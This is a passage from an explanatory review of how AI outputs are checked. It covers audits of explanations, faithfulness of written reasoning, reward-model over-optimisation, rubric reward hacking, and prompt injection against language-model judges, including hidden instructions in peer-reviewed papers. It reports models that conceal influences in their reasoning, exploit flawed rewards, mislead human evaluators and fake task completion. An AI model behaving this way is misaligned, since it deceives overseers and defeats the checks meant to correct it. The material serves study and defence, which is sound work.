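Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates on data the examiner chooses. With the source code and training data, the examiner could rule out a manipulated tool, but still couldn't tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

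This argument applies to after-the-fact explanations of individual decisions when the two sides have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues accept that the same tools can help developers find faults in their own models. They also expect much of the criticism not to apply to models simple enough to read directly, but they knew of no research that had tested such models against a dishonest owner.

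Their advice to test the model directly works only if the examiner is testing the model that customers face. A company that recognises an audit could answer the auditor fairly and its customers unfairly, much as Slack and colleagues' models did with LIME. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with no outside reference can't detect this, and proposes adding a second, trusted source of data.

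An auditor can also use what it already knows about the correct answers as a reference. A company that changes its answers to look fair then risks getting too many wrong. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, derived conditions under which this prevents manipulation, and measured how much unfairness a company could still hide. The reference data can't be public, because the company could use it to prepare convincing answers, but publishing the checking code may be harmless.

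### Proving which model an explanation describes

Le Merrer and Trédan called for cryptographic protocols that would let customers verify explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents one for LIME. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model. This stops the bank from inventing a new model for each customer.

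A bank could also keep drawing new sets of LIME's random copies until it liked the explanation. To prevent this, ExpProof has the bank commit to one random number in advance and the customer send another with the query. The program generates the copies from the sum of these numbers, so neither side can choose them. The proof also shows that the model's answers on the copies are genuine and that the resulting formula is close to the best possible.

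On a server with 64 processors, the bank took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 hidden units each, and LIME used only 300 copies. A variant that starts from the nearest point where the model's decision changes took almost five minutes per proof.

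A valid proof shows that LIME gives this explanation for this model, but the explanation may still be misleading. A bank could commit to a model like those of Slack and colleagues, run LIME honestly and prove that it had. The proof would pass, but the explanation would still hide the discrimination. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a company from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the company trained the model.

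*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset using a stated procedure, without revealing the model or the dataset. This would prevent the company from adding a hidden component after training. But the dataset stays secret, so a customer still can't tell whether the company chose it to produce a biased model.

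### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take it as an explanation of the answer. Unlike with LIME, the model writes the explanation itself, and no fixed procedure links the text to the computation behind the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or a note in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning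 was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length and detail were not signs of honesty. Training that rewarded only outcomes improved faithfulness a little before progress stalled. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which a model's explanations disclosed its reliance on a hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or came from the user's suggestion (53.9%). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

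These results suggest that low faithfulness is not inevitable, but the figures depend on what researchers count as an admission. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also didn't test Claude or other closed models, so the study can't show whether those have improved since 2025.

Readers who see only the final answer get much less information. Many models first produce a separate thinking text, which a company might not show to users. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of thinking texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. An auditor who reads the thinking text would therefore catch most of these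 cases, but an honest-looking text can't rule out a hidden influence.

Young also describes an approach called Faithful CoT, in which the language model translates the question into a program and a separate solver runs it. The program is therefore the actual reason for the answer, and anyone can rerun it. This only works for questions that a program can express, and someone still has to check that the program correctly represents the user's question.

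## Reward models under optimisation

Most requests to a language model, such as for an essay or medical advice, cannot be turned into a program that a solver can run. Companies often train models on such requests by scoring the answers with a reward model, a learned checker that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Training then favours whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates.

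### From human comparisons to a score

People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives every answer *A* a number *r*(*A*), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two such numbers into a probability:

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))</sup>)

If *A* scores 3 and *B* scores 2, the formula predicts a person will prefer *A* 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions. A high score therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is correct.

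Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training makes the model give high-scoring answers more often. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual objective as maximising the average of *r* minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model and is 0 if they haven't moved.

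### Why selection defeats an accurate checker

Suppose a reward model judges 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is bad. It misjudges a random answer 0.1% of the time. But if a developer uses the same model to score 1,000 independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the developer keeps a bad answer about 63% of the time, because that is the chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that the 1,000 include at least one.

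Selection also favours answers whose scores are too high by luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a simple case in which the score equals the true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average.

In that simple case, a higher score still means better quality on average. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as the score rose, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Another cause is that optimisation can push a model towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model is less reliable.

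### The laws of 2022

Measuring this effect with people would have required a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

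With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score *R* followed two formulas:

- best-of-*n* selection: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* determines how quickly true reward rises at first, and *β* how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the formula for best-of-*n* gives:

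| *d* | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

True reward peaks at *d* = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2*d*, is zero. The measured score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress up to *d* = 10, where the answers are no better than the starting model's.

These constants are illustrative. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger *d* than best-of-*n* for the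 same improvement, so *d* can't be used to compare the two methods.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model being trained mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

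*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the comparisons are still an incomplete guide to quality.

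Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result, where Gao and colleagues had found no clear one. In their model, the maximum improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Data limits the improvement because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest. No method can do better than finding the best of those answers, and the expected quality of the best of *m* random answers grows only like √log *m*.

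Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The 500-fold increase in data across that range raises √log *M* by only about 40%. Under the rule, developers should also let *K* grow with log *M*, since moving further from the starting model than the data supports risks over-optimisation. The tests used best-of-*n* and a related method that reweights existing answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained models to future work.

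### Training that misleads human evaluators

Optimisation can also defeat human checkers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

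The researchers trained the question-answering models against reward models built from human judgements. One learned from evaluations of this task, and the other from general preferences expressed by users of the website Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

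| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often overall, although the models were barely more accurate. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

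When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the rates may differ for other models or more careful reviewers. Studies in 2026 found the same gap between approval and quality when a language model does the approving.

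### Finding the errors before training does

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before they use it in training. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model rated highly and a second reward model rated poorly. Human judges then compared these answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the target model rated the trained model's answer higher but the judges preferred the ordinary one.

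| Target | Success of deliberate search | Success of ordinary over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

All three reward models were easy to fool despite ranking among the best on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Each had different weaknesses, and answers that fooled one usually didn't fool another. The exact percentages are uncertain because the human judges examined only 50 examples for each method.

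Adversarial training repairs the reward model by adding such answers to the comparison data as the losing side of a pair. In experiments with a smaller reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs, trained a new model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Training against the repaired model kept improving the language model for two to three times as many steps as before. The repaired model was much harder to exploit, but its RewardBench score hardly changed, rising from 83.3 to 84.0.

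The repair triples the computation required, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacking answers were too similar. The search also depends on disagreement between two reward models, so it can't find a bad answer that both rate highly. It stopped finding successful attacks after two rounds, but the reward model may still have errors.

### Ensembles and limits on distance

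An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the lowest score. If three models give a bad answer 9, 8 and 2, the lowest score exposes it, but if all three give it 9, the ensemble is no better than a single model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared ways of combining scores from several reward models. In best-of-*n* selection, taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented over-optimisation in all the tests. Averaging the scores failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, even the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty.

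*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better if their members were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Members that shared this stage and differed only in later training made more similar mistakes. But even separately pretrained members had some errors in common, and training against the ensemble exploited those errors.

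Disagreement is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that its correlation with true quality was only −0.05 for a normal model's answers, but −0.70 for answers from their deliberate search. Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but small differences mean little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar result from 2022, when Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next and did no better than choosing at random.

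A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, where the reward model is more reliable. However, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, and did not improve true reward for any given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. A limit on distance also applies equally to good and bad changes, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

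### Rewards that a program can compute

If a task has an answer key, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares each answer with the key. These programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Rule-based programs can still accept wrong answers. One accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct number was at least 10,000.

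Random errors do less damage than these rates suggest. If the checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones at random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − *a* − *b*. Training slows but still moves in the right direction as long as this factor is positive. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without the errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so this tolerance varies.

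Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful than errors it cannot. In a controlled test on arithmetic, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because adding the word was easier than solving the problem. The model did not learn to exploit a similar fault that worked only half the time. A checker's overall false-accept rate is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen in training.

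Developers can't tell from the reward alone that a model is getting more wrong answers accepted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides accepted answers into correct ones and wrong ones. Suppose a checker at first accepts 60 of every 100 answers, of which 50 are correct and 10 are wrong. Later it accepts 80, of which 40 are correct and 40 are wrong. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points while correctness has fallen by 10. To notice this, developers need a measure of correctness that they don't use as a reward, such as hidden tests.

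### Rubrics

Many developers now use rubrics for medical advice and other open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model acting as judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the score easier to inspect than a reward model's single number, but the judge can be wrong about a criterion, and the list can leave out something important.

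In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with either a weak or a strong judge and used three leading models from different companies as a reference. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

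The stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubrics. On medical questions, reference models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including content such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little penalised errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

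*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers to the way rubrics add up points. If a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer can omit the advice to seek emergency care and still score 90%. Training a small model on such rewards raised its score on its rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Increasing the KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning.

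The proposed repair, ProRubric, combines related criteria into groups and awards a group's points only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. With these changes, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

Other repairs reduce false accepts directly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was a constant target. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack general-purpose rubrics and another rewrite the criteria that failed. The table gives false-accept rates before and after these repairs, along with those for a stronger judge from Mahmoud and colleagues. Each study counts false accepts differently,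 so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Repair | What the rate counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, medical | Newly accepted criteria that three reference models all reject | 65% | 15–21% |
| Stronger judge, science | The same | 75% | 19–28% |
| Omitting about half the criteria at random, medical | Criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects | 40.4% | 37.2% |
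| Omitting about half the criteria at random, science | The same | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Rewriting criteria after attacks | Attacks that score highly and that another model confirms as violations | 46.4% | 36.0% |

The stronger judge made the largest difference but costs much more to run. Random omission costs almost nothing, and it slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with omission and 21.5 points without it.

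Some fixes target a specific weakness. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned points by claiming to be correct. When the judge had to find supporting text for each criterion, their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned during training to fool the language-model part of its checker, and that adding one general check on style stopped this.

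Developers can also repair a rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between writing bad answers that get full marks and revising the rubric to catch them. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods.

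The attacks in *PReMISE* come closest to forging evidence against a public checker, because the attacking model could read the criteria. Before the repair, *PReMISE*'s detailed rubrics were easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, and Roy and colleagues think the precise wording gave the attacker a clearer target. A more aggressive rewrite reduced successful attacks to 29.9%, but judges then agreed less often on the scores. The model that confirmed the violations also made mistakes. Human annotators agreed with 72.7% of the cases it flagged.

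## Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge answers without a rubric, and some conferences use them to help review research papers. In both cases, whoever writes the answer or paper supplies part of the judge's input. A forger can use that text to give the judge instructions or to make bad work look good.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Language-model judges work in three main ways:

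- In pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers and reports how often the model wins.
- In scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number. MT-Bench does this for 80 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 10.
- In comparison with a reference, the judge also receives the correct answer and decides whether the response matches it.

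Leaderboards use the first two because collecting enough human votes for a new model can take months, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They also cite a test in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for human annotators. GPT-4 did well on ordinary answers, but the test included no attempts to fool the judge.

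Training often uses judges that compare answers with a reference, since correct answers can take too many forms for a simple program to match. Peer review is turning to AI because there are so many papers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that AAAI also gave every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores, and people still made the decisions.

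The checker for composite numbers in the first section receives two numbers, which cannot change its code. A language-model judge receives one long text, which a program builds by pasting the question and the answer into a template that contains the judge's instructions. Headings or quotation marks usually mark where the question and the answer begin and end. The judge must work out from this text which parts are instructions and which part is the answer, and it can get this wrong because an answer can contain headings, quotation marks and instructions of its own. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection, and *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) traces them to systems that do not separate data from instructions.

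### A constant answer that topped three leaderboards

Zheng and colleagues tested judges with a program that ignored every question and always returned the same text. The text didn't answer any of the questions, so no human judge would have preferred it. They submitted the program to three benchmarks, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified model in October 2024 |
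|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers assumed a cheater who could query the judge but had never seen the benchmark's questions. Their first attempts, persuasive texts written with ChatGPT, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge failed when the text imitated the layout of the judge's template, because it processed the imitation as the real answers. A handwritten text of this kind won 76.8% of the time. An automated search, which used questions from a separate public collection, raised that to 86.5%.

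AlpacaEval corrects its win rates for length because judges tend to favour long answers. The constant text was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9%.

The handwritten text won only 2.9% and 0.4% of the time with two open-weight judges from the Llama 3 family. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models were worse at following instructions and so less easily misled by them. But after a search aimed at each judge, the win rate was above 95% for both. A judge's resistance to one text was therefore poor evidence that it would resist a forger who could keep trying.

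### Accepting replies with no content

A language model judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The model in training had learned to reply with a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these replies.

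The researchers then tested various judges on five sets of questions, ranging from school arithmetic to general knowledge. They gave the judges ten replies that were only blank space, punctuation or stock opening phrases. Because these replies had no content, every acceptance was an error. The last column of the table gives each judge's highest false-accept rate for any combination of reply and question set.

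| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty replies | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not necessarily harder to fool, since Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a possible reason, which is that judges, especially larger ones, may solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the reply. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question and left only the reply and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7%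 to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning, where a judge often needs to see the question, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge in the table on 160,000 existing examples and 20,000 new ones. Each new example was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. None of the ten test replies was among them, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. It also remained accurate on ordinary answers and agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the original 160,000 examples, but the new ones mattered more for the worst case.

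Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

A search would reveal more of a judge's weaknesses than a fixed list of ten replies. Gupta and Joshi report later work that used each judge's output probabilities to search for short pieces of text that would change its verdict. The search pushed false-accept rates above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. These rates are an upper bound, because much of the text the search found looked unnatural. More realistic additions produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on Llama-based judges and at most 23% on Qwen- or Gemma-based ones.

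### Judges in 2026

Newer tests suggest that the best models now resist planted instructions much better, but the attacks differ, so the results don't show how 2026 models would do on the earlier tests. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) added planted instructions to established benchmarks for judges, and the judges' accuracy often rose. Claude Haiku's accuracy went from 74.6% to 88.1% when the answers contained a note to the evaluator, apparently because it counted the note against the answer. Smaller "decision models", which are possible replacements for full language-model judges, did less well. One misjudged 50% to 58% of cases with nested instructions.

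*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an attacking model could change its approach over several turns. One task was to get a research paper accepted by inventing authority, for example by forging a change to a reviewer's score. As the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 60 attempts against a copy of itself, but succeeded in one of 60 against GPT-5.4 and 47 of 60 against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixty failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, which would be enough for a forger with unlimited attempts. Resistance also depended on the task, and Opus was the weakest of the three defenders at protecting a secret, failing in 38 of 60 attempts.

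Current judges remain sensitive to style. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same after a rewrite changed an answer's tone but not its content. On a set of audited items, GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept 9% of its verdicts after angry rewrites, and Claude Opus kept about 42% after sad ones.

Judges can also mistake activity for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell agents that had completed a task from agents that only appeared to have. Each judge's score was the probability that it ranked a random real success above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five judge models with various prompts never exceeded 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640, and 0.632 when given the full task specification. The judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of completion, even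 if the agent had never made the required change.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 papers, by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The authors used white or microscopic text, which people would overlook but a language model would read. Lin searched the preprint server arXiv and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed the strengths and minor weaknesses that the review should include. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

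The true number of papers with hidden instructions was probably higher. Authors benefit from such an instruction only during review, and they can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replies that someone setting a real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, whereas all of these instructions were requests for praise.

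It is less clear how well the instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which planted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

The machine-learning conference ICML responded in 2025 with a statement, reprinted in Willison (2025), calling a hidden request for a favourable review "scientific misconduct", even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. ICML compared such a request to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is forbidden to take one. By November, at least one other conference was screening for hidden text. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper that conference had rejected before review because it contained hidden text. One way to screen is to compare the text stored in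 the file with the text that a program recognises in an image of the page.

ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 set out two policies. One banned language models from reviewing, and the other allowed limited uses, such as help with understanding a paper. To catch reviewers who broke the rules, the organisers used the authors' trick of hiding instructions in papers, so that a review written by a language model would contain telltale signs (Library Learning Space, 2026, reposting a *Nature* report). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 398 reviewers had broken the rules. ICML rejected the 497 papers these reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions.

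NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid instructions in papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a reviewer who noticed the same text in all four papers she had to review and called it a "poor mechanism". A reviewer who spots the text can remove it, so the method mainly catches careless people. A third conference, ICLR, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and rejected papers whose authors had used them extensively without saying so.

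Hidden instructions have since turned up in published work. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of a biomechanics journal retracted a paper containing one. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis made such a retraction, saying the study had breached its editorial policies. Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction inside a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain the instruction, which supports Lin's suspicion that authors remove them from their papers.

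Screening for hidden text can't stop authors who game AI reviews with visible wording that a human reader would find unobjectionable. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only the abstract improved AI reviews in about 38% of cases, and in over 50% of cases where the first AI review had recommended rejection. The strongest version of the attack raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and one dollar per paper, and didn't require knowing which model would write the review. A conference could hardly ban such rewording, because it is hard to tell from ordinary editing.

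### Training a checker against a dishonest prover

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge once, with one kind of forgery. A prover–verifier game repeats the process with new forgeries each time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large language model played both a "helpful" prover, which had to convince a much smaller verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover, which had to convince it with wrong ones.

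Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier, telling it each time which role to play.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far a solution's score was above the average for its batch. If a wrong solution scored 2 points above average, the sneaky prover gained 2 points and the helpful prover lost 2. For a correct solution, these rewards were swapped. Either prover lost 1 point for any solution at or below average, so both had to write convincing solutions to earn a positive reward.

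The verifiers became harder to fool over five rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate sneaky provers against each verifier, with several different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers found a weakness within 8,000 training steps in verifiers that had about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until the last round. The method failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, which may have been too weak to check the solutions at all. It also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

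The researchers also wanted solutions that people could check, so they gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model solved many more problems, but its solutions became so strange that contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. In the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

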